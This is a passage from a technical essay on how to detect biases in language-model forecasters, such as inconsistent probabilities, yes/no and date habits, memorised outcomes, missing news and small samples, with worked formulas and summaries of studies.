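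*Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025), a study of language models that simulate traders' reactions to European Central Bank press conferences, separates the noise that comes from repeated sampling, from changing to an equivalent prompt, and from changing the model. Running one prompt many times measures only the sampling noise. A forecaster could give the same forecast every time on one wording, and a forecast 10 points higher every time on another.

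Sampling more answers per question also can't make up for having too few questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes the variation in a model's answers to a fixed question from the variation due to which questions a test includes. Averaging a model's answers to each question reduces only the first kind. A hundred samples on each of 20 events would measure the model's randomness precisely, but the estimate of b would still be based on 20 outcomes.

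## Answer habits exposed by related questions

Asking a logically related question can sometimes reveal an error that resampling misses because the model repeats it in every answer. For example, if a model gives an event a 30% chance and its opposite a 50% chance, at least one forecast is wrong, because the two should add up to 100%. Like the tests for predictable changes of mind, this check doesn't require knowing the outcome.

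### A sure loss

A bettor could exploit these two forecasts if the model had to sell tickets at the prices they imply. A ticket that pays £1 if the event happens would cost 30p, and one that pays £1 if it doesn't would cost 50p. The bettor could buy both for 80p and collect £1 whatever happens, gaining 20p. If the forecasts summed to more than 100%, the bettor could profit by selling both tickets to the model instead.

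Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds on a theorem Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. Under this theorem, a bettor can find a Dutch book exactly when no single probability distribution could have produced all the forecasts.

### Habit or misreading?

Suppose a model reads the evidence, forms an estimate q for the event, and then adds the same amount h to whatever it is asked about. Its answers are

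event: q + h

opposite: (1 − q) + h

and they sum to 1 + 2h. Answers of 30% and 50% sum to 80%, so h is −10 points and q is 40%. This model habitually gives low numbers.

A misreading of the evidence changes q but not the sum. If the evidence warrants 70% but the model misreads an article and settles on 40%, it will answer 40% to the question and 60% to its negation, which sum to 100%. The habit does change the sum, so a researcher can measure it straight away, but has to wait for outcomes to check q.

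This separation requires the model to use the same evidence for both questions. A search about whether a minister will resign may find rumours of a resignation, while a search about whether she will stay finds statements of support. Supplying the same articles for both questions removes that problem. One odd pair is still weak evidence of a habit, because if each answer varies randomly by 10 points, the sum of two answers varies by about 14. Over 100 pairs, the average sum has a standard error of only 1.4 points. The researcher must average the sums themselves, because squared or absolute differences from 100% don't cancel out and would make noise look like a habit.

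### Ten consistency checks

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) extended the negation test to ten checks. They took resolved questions from forecasting platforms and news articles, had GPT-4o write logically related ones, and asked the forecasters each question separately.

Their main measure imagines a bettor trading against a market maker whose prices start at the model's forecasts and move as the bettor trades. Moving an event's price from F to p earns ln p − ln F if the event happens and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − F) if it doesn't. The violation score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. For an event forecast at F and its opposite at G, it is

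−2 ln[√(F(1 − G)) + √((1 − F)G)]

For forecasts of 30% and 50%, the bettor moves the prices to 39.6% and 60.4% and is guaranteed a profit of 0.043, which is the pair's score. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly what forecasts of 50% and 60% would get. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to 10 points away from 100%, but they score 0.057 because the same gap produces a higher score near certainty.

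The table gives the correlation between each check's violation scores and the forecasters' Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The last column shows how often o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, failed the check on platform questions.

| Check | Requirement | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini's failures |
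|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | Same forecast for two wordings of A | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% |
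| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |
| Double conditional | The same rule for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chances of B and not B | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% |
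| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The conditional checks tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions, but the negation check did so on only one. Part of the overall correlation exists because better models generally do better across tasks. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets, not far below the correlations for all ten checks. Only 14 forecasters were tested on the platform questions, and several of them were the same model with a different prompt.

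An experiment by Paleka and colleagues gives a better idea of whether inconsistency causes inaccuracy. They replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the prices the bettor would have moved them to. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

Training a model to forecast doesn't reliably make its answers to related questions consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) ran the same consistency checks on Qwen3-8B before and after such training. Overall violations fell by 15% and violations of the "and" check fell by 75%, but results on the negation check got worse.

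### Newer models

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, on next-day share returns. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked 14 questions, each in a separate conversation, covering every range, combination of ranges and opposite. They measured inconsistency as the largest sure profit per £1 of tickets, counting each ticket at the amount it could pay out. The forecasts can be made consistent by moving each one by no more than this amount, and a smaller limit would not be enough. For forecasts of 30% for an event and 50% for its opposite, the measure is 0.10, because raising each by 10 points, to 40% and 60%, makes them add up to 100%.

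The average adjustment ranged from 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more consistent models were generally more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five runs 95% of the time, so noise explains little of its remaining inconsistency. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt increased the inconsistency, sometimes about tenfold. The most damaging remarks were that the user had a gut feeling the probability was around 70% and that the user felt optimistic. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the inconsistency almost vanished. Researchers looking for answer habits should therefore ask related questions in separate conversations, as different users would.

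Questions about real events produced much larger gaps. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* reports results for GPT-5.1 with web search on ForecastBench questions. The model's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the sum was typically off by about 22 points. For sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the sum was typically off by about 47 points.

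Averaging ten runs cut these gaps to about 11 points for opposites and 42 for the larger sets. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the noise variance to a tenth, so noise must have caused about 85% of the squared error for opposites but only about a quarter of it for the larger sets. Most of the inconsistency in the larger sets therefore repeats from run to run. Separate searches for each question may have contributed to the inconsistency. Because the paper squares the errors, its figures don't show whether the sums were too high or too low.

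### A preference for yes or no

Early language models were biased toward "no". In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) tested Google's PaLM 2 on questions from a prediction market for Google employees. The model tended to call most events unlikely, and its forecasts for an event and its opposite failed to sum to 1. If a model calls both unlikely, the sum will be too low. Most of the market's questions resolved "no", so calling most events unlikely improved PaLM 2's Brier score. To remove that advantage, Pratt and colleagues separately scored forecasts for events that happened and events that didn't, then averaged the two scores.

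Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Scientific Progress with Artificial Intelligence*, measured the habit in six later models. They turned published scientific results into questions whose right answer was always "yes", such as whether a method would achieve a certain result by a certain month. They also wrote altered versions, with a higher threshold or an extra condition, for which the right answer was "no". Their bias index is the share of original questions a model got right minus the share of altered ones, so it runs from −1 for a model that always says "no" to +1 for one that always says "yes".

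| Model | "Yes" to original claims | "Yes" to altered claims | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18% | 22% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 23% | −0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 30% | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 47% | 51% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 60% | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 93% | 91% | +0.8 |

An index of −0.6 is not enough to establish a bad habit. Most specific scientific claims don't come true by a given month, and the altered claims are not strict opposites of the originals, so a careful forecaster could reasonably answer "no" to both. But Llama 3.3 almost always answered "yes" and GPT-OSS-20B often answered "no" to the same questions, and the evidence can't justify both patterns. Each model's rate of "yes" answers also differed by less than 5 points between true and false claims. The answers therefore depended much more on the model than on the claim it was asked about.

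### Favourite dates

Wu and colleagues also asked the models to name the month when each advance would become public. The answers clustered on particular dates, most clearly for Llama 3.3, which often chose dates around mid-2025. All six models tended to name dates that were too late, with median errors ranging from 4 months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o.

Llama 3.3 scored 0.50 for dates, on a scale where 1 is the exact month, while the next best model scored 0.30. Its lead probably comes more from a default date than from skill. The average advance in the test appeared in February 2025, so someone who always answered "mid-2025" would have done fairly well. A similar test on advances from 2028 would expose the habit, but related questions can expose it now. A researcher could ask when AI systems will first reach 83%, 90% and 95% on some benchmark. A model that gives the same month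 each time is probably relying on a default date, much as a model that gives the same probability for every deadline is ignoring the deadline.

### Optimism, or high numbers for everything?

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, applied the negation test to good and bad outcomes. They wrote 60 everyday scenarios, such as a person taking an exam, and asked 16 models separately for the chances of success and failure on a scale from 0 to 100. They then calculated

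skew = success − (100 − failure)

and called a positive result optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen models had a positive skew, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two were Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7. In 15 further scenarios, the text stated the base rate, for example that a programme accepts 25% of applicants. Every model then reported the stated figure, and the skew was zero.

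The skew is real, but "optimism" is a doubtful name for it because the formula can be rewritten as success + failure − 100, which treats the two outcomes alike. If the evidence warrants 50%, a model that answers 80% for success and 20% for failure is optimistic, yet its skew is zero. A model that answers 60% for both has a skew of +20. The paper's opening example, a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, has a skew of −15 and would count as pessimistic.

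The results are therefore better evidence that most of these models overstate the chance of the outcome named in the question, and that the two Claude models understate it. To test for optimism, a researcher could ask about the same football result on behalf of each team's supporters and see whether the forecast changes.

The models had zero skew when given base rates, which suggests that they don't add a fixed amount to every answer. The skew appears when they have to work out a probability themselves. GPT-OSS-120B had a skew of +6.3 on the everyday scenarios, though it was the most consistent model on share returns, where the prompt supplied 60 past values.

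Cho and Koshiyama also compared models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. This training lowered the skew by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen pairs and raised it by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama pairs. That is good evidence that this training affects the habit, although the two largest Llama models often gave unusable answers beforehand.

### The Bayesian sampler

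Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, went further than recording violations. They asked whether the violations fit the Bayesian sampler, a theory of how people judge probabilities. According to the theory, a person imagines N cases, counts the number S in which the event happens, and moves the result towards 50% because a small sample is unreliable:

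answer = (S + β)/(N + 2β)

A larger β pulls answers more strongly towards 50%. With N = 10 and β = 1, someone whose imagined cases include the event 10% of the time will answer 17% on average, and someone whose imagined cases include it 90% of the time will answer 83%.

With these two numbers, forecasts for an event and its opposite should still sum to 100% on average, because the pulls on the two forecasts cancel. But three exclusive outcomes with underlying probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% should get average answers of 50%, 33% and 25%, which sum to 108%. Each additional outcome would add 8 points. Repeated answers should also vary most for events near 50%, with a standard deviation of 13 points, compared with 8 points for an event at 10%.

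Zhu and Griffiths found that language models broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled people's errors, and that their repeated answers varied most in the middle of the scale. They proposed the Bayesian sampler as an explanation for both.

This diagnosis is stronger than a list of violations, which almost any fault could produce. The sampler predicts the direction and size of the violations, and which ones should not occur. A researcher can estimate N and β from some questions and test the predictions on others. If the predictions hold, the researcher can reverse the same formula to recover the underlying estimate, turning an average answer of 17% back into 10%.

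The evidence for this diagnosis is mixed. Answers near 0% or 100% have less room to vary, so many other theories would also predict greater variation in the middle. GPT-5.1's errors fit the sampler in one respect, since noise explained most of the inconsistency between opposites but little of it in larger sets of outcomes. The skews in Cho and Koshiyama's study count against the simple version of the sampler, in which forecasts for opposites can't sum to 117% on average. GPT-OSS-120B's nearly identical answers don't fit a small sample either, and a very large sample would remove the pull towards 50%.

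### Consistent but wrong

Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them accurate. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts are inconsistent, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The smallest correction sets both to 45%. If the right answers were 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve, but if they were 40% and 30%, the correction makes the first forecast wrong.

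*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* tested this kind of correction on GPT-5.1's forecasts. The correction removed every inconsistency the researchers checked for and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts also made them fully consistent, but worsened the score by 4.0%. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and revise them, which improved the score by 9.3%. The improvement was 9.7% when the training didn't reward consistency, so the gain in accuracy evidently came from combining the evidence rather than from consistency.

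A forecaster can even pass every consistency check without knowing anything. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150% is consistent. Timid, the hypothetical forecaster that underreacts to news, is a less extreme case. After good news it gives an event a 60% chance and would give the opposite 40%, so no bettor can be sure of a profit. But the event happens 70% of the time, so a bettor who repeatedly buys tickets for 60p that pay £1 if it happens will gain 10p per ticket on average.

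## Patterns caused by memorised outcomes, missing news or too few questions

Consistency checks can't catch a forecaster like Timid, so a researcher has to compare forecasts with outcomes. Past events are the quickest to use, but the model may have read about them in training, as GPT-3.5 had for most of Bybee's newspaper data. This contamination, known as look-ahead bias, can hide a forecaster's flaws or make a rational forecaster look flawed.

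### Half-remembered outcomes

Suppose a forecast stands at 100, news arrives that justifies raising it to 104, and the outcome is 110. A rational forecaster revises by +4 and has an error of +6. A model that interprets the news correctly but has also partly memorised the outcome might forecast 107, midway between 104 and 110. Its revision is +7 and its error is +3. If the outcome had been 98, the model would have forecast 101 after the same news, a revision of +1. Its revisions look prescient because they are larger when the outcome is higher, even though the news is the same.

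Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, a paper they first drafted in December 2025, describe this with a simple formula:

forecast = rational forecast + γL × surprise

The surprise is the outcome minus the rational forecast. L measures how well the model has memorised that outcome, and γ measures how much memorisation affects its forecasts. Both run from 0 to 1. The model's error is therefore (1 − γL) times the surprise, and its average squared error is (1 − γL)² times the rational forecaster's. If γL is one half, the model's average squared error is a quarter of the rational forecaster's.

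The effect of a memorised outcome on the error-on-revision coefficient, b, depends on which forecasts the memory affects. If it pulls both forecasts halfway to the outcome, errors and revisions both shrink by half and b stays the same. But a news article that names a company and a date could trigger a memory that the first prompt didn't. Suppose the memory pulls only the second forecast halfway to the outcome (γL = 0.5), and the news and the later surprise have equal variance. A model that weighs the news perfectly then has b = 0.25/1.25 = +0.2 and seems to underreact. A diagnostic forecaster with θ = 0.5, whose b should be −0.33, gets −0.03 and seems almost rational.

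### Asking a model what it remembers

Gao and colleagues measured Llama-3.3-70B's memory of share prices without showing it any news. They gave it a company's name, ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. The total probability the model gives to "up" and "down" indicates how strongly it recalls the day. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares rose by as much as 318% after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of 99.99%.

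This measure's average reached about 0.88 for 2020. For 2024, after the model's training data ended, the measure was below 0.0001 on all 7,806 queries. The recalled direction also predicted actual returns, but only in the half of cases where recall was strongest.

The main test used 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, which the model rated good, neutral or bad for the share price. A rating one step higher went with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher when the model recalled nothing about the day, and 0.30 points higher when it was certain. Memory is the obvious explanation, though news may also move prices more on heavily reported days. The extra effect was not statistically significant in 2024, but recall hardly varied that year, so the regression was unlikely to detect one. The ratings still predicted returns in 2024, so the model was not relying on memory alone.

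*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) applies the same idea by comparing the model's forecasts with a benchmark currency portfolio built entirely from the model's memory of past returns.

### Telling a model to forget

Many studies tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checked whether this works. One prompt gave US interest rates, growth and inflation as of May 2005, told the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002, and asked for the interest rate a year later. A second prompt contained the same figures and restriction but gave the current date as February 2030. A model that used only the permitted information should give the same range of answers to both.

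The researchers repeated this for 80 quarterly dates and three variables, with 100 answers to each prompt. Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 failed on every variable. The gaps were widest around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the figures from November 2008, all three models forecast lower interest rates, inflation and growth under the real date than under the fake one.

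The models clearly didn't obey the restriction, but they may not have used the outcomes. Someone forecasting in November 2008 would have known about the events of the previous three years, which the prompt had ruled out. Eliseev and Seleznev read samples of the models' explanations and found very few direct references to anything after the forecast date. To check whether the models react to the date itself, they also moved it through years the models knew nothing about. The answers shifted, but usually by much less.

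Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* that memorised outcomes leak into forecasts. They tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions, some resolved before every model's training data ended and some after. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48% of their advantage on the older questions. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covers that period, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ends in September 2024, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 scored slightly better on later questions that neither model could have memorised.

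The instruction removed 91% of the advantage on business questions but only 33% on politics, perhaps because the press covers elections and wars heavily. A model could therefore appear to handle political news better than business news only because it has memorised more political outcomes. Reading its reasoning is unlikely to expose this, since more than 98% of the reasoning in Li and colleagues' audit contained no forbidden information. Memorised information can also appear openly in a model's answers. Rillo (2025), in *Representative Agents in Disguise*, told models to use nothing from after June 2019 and asked them about future risks. In the worst case, 95.6% of the answers used terms related to COVID-19.

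### Figures that were not out yet

Tests of revisions also require knowing what information the model had at each date. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve Board study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model recalled past unemployment and inflation closely but missed many quarterly swings in economic growth. When they asked for the growth figure as first published, its answers resembled a blend of about 66% first estimate and 34% later revision. A model "forecasting" from its memory of the latest growth figure may therefore be using a correction that statisticians made years later.

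The researchers then asked the model to imagine it was 5pm on each day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014, and to name the latest month for which each of 13 economic indicators was available. On 20.2% of days, most of its answers for at least one indicator named a month whose figure had not yet been released. It missed figures that were already out even more often. In a test of revisions, the first mistake would look like foresight and the second like underreaction. Telling the model not to be too cautious made its answers about construction spending more accurate, but for consumer prices it mostly replaced stale answers with premature ones. It is safer to put the figures available on each date in the prompt.

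### Anonymous data and questions about the future

Removing names and dates makes it harder for a model to match a case to something it has memorised. Chen and colleagues did this with share returns, and the approach works well when the task needs only numbers. It works less well for news, because an article about a camera company making drug ingredients identifies Kodak without naming it. The approach also removes information a good forecaster would use. Artificial series avoid memorisation entirely because they have no history to remember.

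For forecasts of real events, the only complete protection against memorised or leaked outcomes is to ask about the future and record the model's answers before the outcome. If the event has already happened, a search tool can reveal the outcome. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for pages related to 393 resolved questions, using Google's date filter to exclude anything from after each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page still gave away the answer. One 2016 article, for example, had a sidebar about a missile launch in December 2023. On 93 questions with such a page, GPT-OSS-120B's Brier score improved from 0.242 with clean pages to 0.108 with pages containing major leaks.

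If the questions are about the future, the researcher has to wait for the outcomes, and the model may have no information about the months before the forecast.

### News the model never saw

For *ChatMacro* (2026), a San Francisco Federal Reserve study, Alam, Boyle and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo every hour from May 2024 to June 2025 to forecast US inflation for the current month and the next twelve. The model had no internet access. The researchers later asked it the same question as if it were an earlier date, going back to January 2019. The table compares its estimates for the current month with the Cleveland Federal Reserve's daily estimates.

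| Period | ChatGPT's squared error as a multiple of Cleveland's | ChatGPT wrong about direction | Cleveland wrong about direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023, asked afterwards | 2.2 | 24% | 18% |
| May 2023 to April 2024, asked afterwards | 12.8 | 67% | 8% |
| May 2024 to June 2025, asked live | 7.3 | 54% | 15% |

The researchers placed the end of the model's knowledge at April 2023, although OpenAI has also given December 2023. Its performance got much worse at that point, a year before the live forecasts began, so the loss of information is a better explanation than the switch to live questions. The earlier results also include a probable leak. When asked to forecast inflation a year ahead as if it were May 2021, the model answered 8.6% in 17.5% of cases. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, and the actual figure was 8.53%.

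In the live period, the forecasts for the following year hardly changed from month to month. The model had received no news to react to, but someone comparing its forecasts with the news would conclude that it underreacted severely. Missing news may not fully explain the lack of change. When Alam and colleagues added the top ten search results to the prompt, the forecasts moved more but did not necessarily become more accurate.

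Missing news looks like underreaction when errors are compared with the news, but not when they are compared with the model's own revisions. Suppose good news warrants a move from 50% to 70%, and a model finds the article half the time and moves to 70% whenever it does. After good news, its average forecast is 60% and its average error is +0.10, both the same as Timid's. But Timid has a b of 1, while this model has a b of 0, because its revisions are correct whenever it makes them. A model that never sees any news and gives slightly noisy answers has a b of about −0.5, which would normally suggest overreaction. A researcher who finds underreaction only in the comparison with the news should therefore check the search step first.

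Missing news can also cause errors that look like a tendency to extrapolate. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a central bank decision where models without search projected the recent trend, while models with search found the bank's split vote and guidance. Over the whole benchmark, search moved forecasts from worse than a constant 50% forecast to better on 41 questions, and from better to worse on 11. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) notes that a model's effective knowledge can end months before the date its developer reports, so even a recent model can lack months of news.

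### What search logs can separate

To tell a failed search from faulty reasoning, a researcher needs a record of what the model searched for, what came back and when. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) built such a record in *ForecastGym* for 150 open questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. Every two days, they sent queries to four commercial search services and saved the results. After the questions closed, they showed four models the saved results in the order they were collected, so that every model worked from the same evidence.

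The models did worse than the market. For the cases with the largest gaps, another run of Gemini 3.8 Flash, given the outcome, looked for a fact that would have improved the forecast and checked whether the models had received it. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models hadn't received as to misreading.

One of the misreadings was on a question about whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All four models had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, yet three of them put the probability between 43% and 60%, while the market put it at 6%. In another case, better reasoning about the search results would not have helped much, because no search service returned a projection above 46,000 for an album's first-week sales. The market put the probability of sales above 50,000 at 99%, and the album sold 61,000.

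The three-to-one ratio is only a rough guide. A judge that knows the outcome can easily find a fact that seems decisive, and any forecast that missed badly will look as if it should have moved further towards the outcome. A more reliable test would be to give the same model the missing article and measure how far its forecast moves. If the move is about right on average, the search caused the error.

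*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) also found that, on questions with known answers, missing evidence caused most errors in five of six agents. All six used the same search engine, and the study attributes the missing evidence to their queries. A developer whose agent has this problem should improve the agent's queries before replacing the search engine.

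A model's memory of its earlier work can also affect how much it revises its forecasts. In Tao and colleagues' study, Gemini's average revision was 76% as large as the market's when it had notes from previous rounds, and 124% as large when it had no memory. The same model, reading the same new articles, could therefore appear to underreact or overreact depending on its scaffold.

### How many questions a test needs

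With memory and missing news under control, a pattern can still be luck. If single outcomes vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of 0.45, the average error over n independent questions has a standard error of 0.45/√n. An average error of size d is two standard errors from zero when

n = (2 × 0.45/d)²

| Average error | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 81 |
| 5 points | 324 |
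| 2 points | 2,025 |
| 1 point | 8,100 |

Even with 2,025 questions, a true error of 2 points would pass the two-standard-error threshold only about half the time, because chance can make the measured error smaller than the true one. It would take about 4,100 questions for that error to pass four times out of five. ForecastGym's 144 scored questions could reveal an average error of about 7.5 points. A statistical tie such as FutureEval's is therefore weak evidence that both sides are free of small biases.

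These figures assume that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. Ten questions about technology shares in the same week tend to resolve the same way. If questions come in groups of k and the errors within a group have correlation c, the required number of questions grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)c. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and detecting a 2-point error takes 5,670 questions instead of 2,025. Tao and colleagues allowed only one question per event and treated all forecasts on a question as one unit when calculating uncertainty. Counting each of their 614 question-and-date combinations separately would have made the results look more certain than they were.

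### Newsworthy questions and repeated tests

The way researchers choose questions can create a bias that a larger sample won't remove. Suppose 1,000 events each have a 10% chance of happening, and someone writes questions afterwards from news reports. The press covers half of the 100 events that happened and 5% of the 900 that didn't. That makes 95 questions, of which 53% resolve "yes". A forecaster who correctly gives every event 10% has an average error of +0.43 on these questions and seems to underestimate the chance of change. Writing the questions before the outcomes are known prevents this.

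Choosing questions by what people know at the time limits what a test can find, though it doesn't bias a rational forecaster's errors. Tao and colleagues excluded markets priced below 10% or above 90%, so their results provide little evidence about forecasts of events that traders consider nearly certain either way. More than half of their cases were standard sports bets, where the models came within 0.004 of the market's Brier score. Almost all of the gap between the models and the market came from the other questions, so an average over the whole set understates the gap on those questions.

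Running many tests weakens the evidence further. If a forecaster has no fault and a researcher runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 needs a p-value below 0.25%. A 2-point error then needs about 4,600 questions to reach that threshold on average. Eliseev and Seleznev applied this correction across their 80 dates. Their smallest p-values were about 0.0001, which the correction raises to 0.008, still well below 0.05.

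The correction works only if the researcher counts every test, including those that showed no pattern. Researchers can easily lose count with a language model, because trying another prompt, topic or horizon takes minutes. One remedy is to divide the questions at random before looking at any results. A researcher with 4,000 independent questions could search half of them for patterns, then test only the most promising pattern on the other half.

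## Telling one faulty rule from another

Several faulty rules will usually fit the same error pattern, even after memorised outcomes, missing news and luck have been ruled out. A negative error-on-revision coefficient (b), for example, could come from exaggerating news, from expecting every deviation to last, or from random variation in the answers. To choose between the rules, a researcher can compare the results each rule would produce on several tests. If more than one rule still fits, the researcher can change the forecaster's inputs so that the remaining rules give different answers.

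### Six rules and their predictions

The table assumes that slow updating moves the forecast halfway to the warranted one each time, that diagnostic expectations have strength θ = 0.5, and that exaggerated persistence is halfway between the true persistence and 1. The entrenched forecaster reads the news correctly, but its own reasoning then moves its forecast a quarter further from 50%. The noisy forecaster is rational apart from independent random errors. The shock column shows how much forecasts one and five periods ahead respond to the latest shock, as a multiple of the warranted response when ρ = 0.6. Asterisks mark results that depend on the environment or on how the researcher runs the test.

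| Rule | b | Perceived persistence at ρ = 0 | Perceived persistence at ρ = 0.9 | Response to a shock (1 and 5 periods) | Martingale Score | Excess movement | Varies on resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow updating | + | 0 | 0.76 | 0.5, 0.5 | + | − | No |
| Diagnostic expectations | − | 0 | 0.99 | 1.5, 1.5 | − | + | No |
| Repeating the last value | −* | 1 | 1 | 1.7, 12.9 | −* | +* | No |
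| Exaggerated persistence | −* | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.3, 4.2 | −* | +* | No |
| Entrenchment | −* | n/a | n/a | n/a | + | − | No |
| Rational with noise | − | 0 | 0.9 | 1, 1 | − | + | Yes* |

Most of the entries follow from formulas given earlier. The slow updater's perceived persistence is new. If it makes a share g of each warranted move, its estimate of the current value gives some of the weight to older values, and the slope of its forecasts on the latest value is

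r = gρ/[1 − (1 − g)ρ²]

The shock column comes from dividing each forecaster's response by the warranted one, ρ^h. This ratio is g for slow updating and 1 + θ for diagnostic expectations at every horizon. It is 1/ρ^h for repeating the last value and (r/ρ)^h for exaggerated persistence, and both of these grow with the horizon.

A slow updater's forecasts lag behind the evidence, so they tend to keep moving in the same direction, which makes the Martingale Score positive. A diagnostic forecaster overshoots and then reverses, which makes the score negative. Neither sign appears in the first revision from a correct starting forecast, so the researcher needs at least three forecasts per question, or two forecasts and the outcome.

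Under the rules of repeating the last value and exaggerated persistence, b can turn positive if the series builds up before it fades. The other two asterisked signs for these rules apply to questions such as "Will the series end above its average?" A forecaster who expects a deviation to last gives these questions probabilities that are too extreme and that drift back towards 50% as the deviation fades. For entrenchment, b is negative if the first forecast was right. If the first forecast was too cautious, moving further was correct and b can be positive. Resampling reveals noise only if the researcher repeats the step that causes it.

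The Martingale Score and excess movement have opposite signs in every row, because both depend on whether forecasts tend to return to the middle. Computing both is a useful check on the calculation, but it doesn't help distinguish these six rules.

The forecast horizon is more informative. Afrouzi and colleagues found that people overreact more at longer horizons. Diagnostic expectations don't predict this, because their excess response is a constant multiple of the warranted response and shrinks in absolute terms as the horizon lengthens. Economists have also designed experiments to separate such rules. In *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025) compared three models that all predict overreaction, including overconfidence in private signals and mistaken beliefs about persistence.

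### Opposite faults with the same Martingale Score

Suppose two forecasters each move from 60% to 65% on half of their questions and from 40% to 35% on the other half. The changes, +5 and −5 points, differ by 10 points, and the starting forecasts differ by 20, so each forecaster has a Martingale Score of 10/20, or 0.5.

One forecaster is a slow updater, still catching up to evidence that warranted 70% or 30% all along. The other is entrenched. Its earlier forecasts of 60% and 40% were right, but its own reasoning has pushed them too far. When the slow updater says 65%, the event happens 70% of the time, so a revision of +5 points comes with an average error of +5 and b is +1. When the entrenched forecaster says 65% after the same revision, the event happens 60% of the time, so the average error is −5 and b is −1. Both forecasters get the positive score that He and colleagues call entrenchment,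 so that score alone can't distinguish the two faults.

In other cases b is the ambiguous measure. Diagnostic expectations and exaggerated persistence both make b negative, and at ρ = 0.9 they produce almost the same perceived persistence, 0.99 and 0.95. On a series of pure noise, perceived persistence is 0 under diagnostic expectations and 0.5 under exaggerated persistence, and 40 or 50 forecasts would be enough to tell the two apart.

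### Changing the input

Important news tends to be recent, to come from several outlets at once and to appear at the top of the search results. If a forecaster changes its forecast too much after such news, any of these features could be responsible, and collecting more recorded forecasts won't show which. An experiment can change one feature and keep the rest the same.

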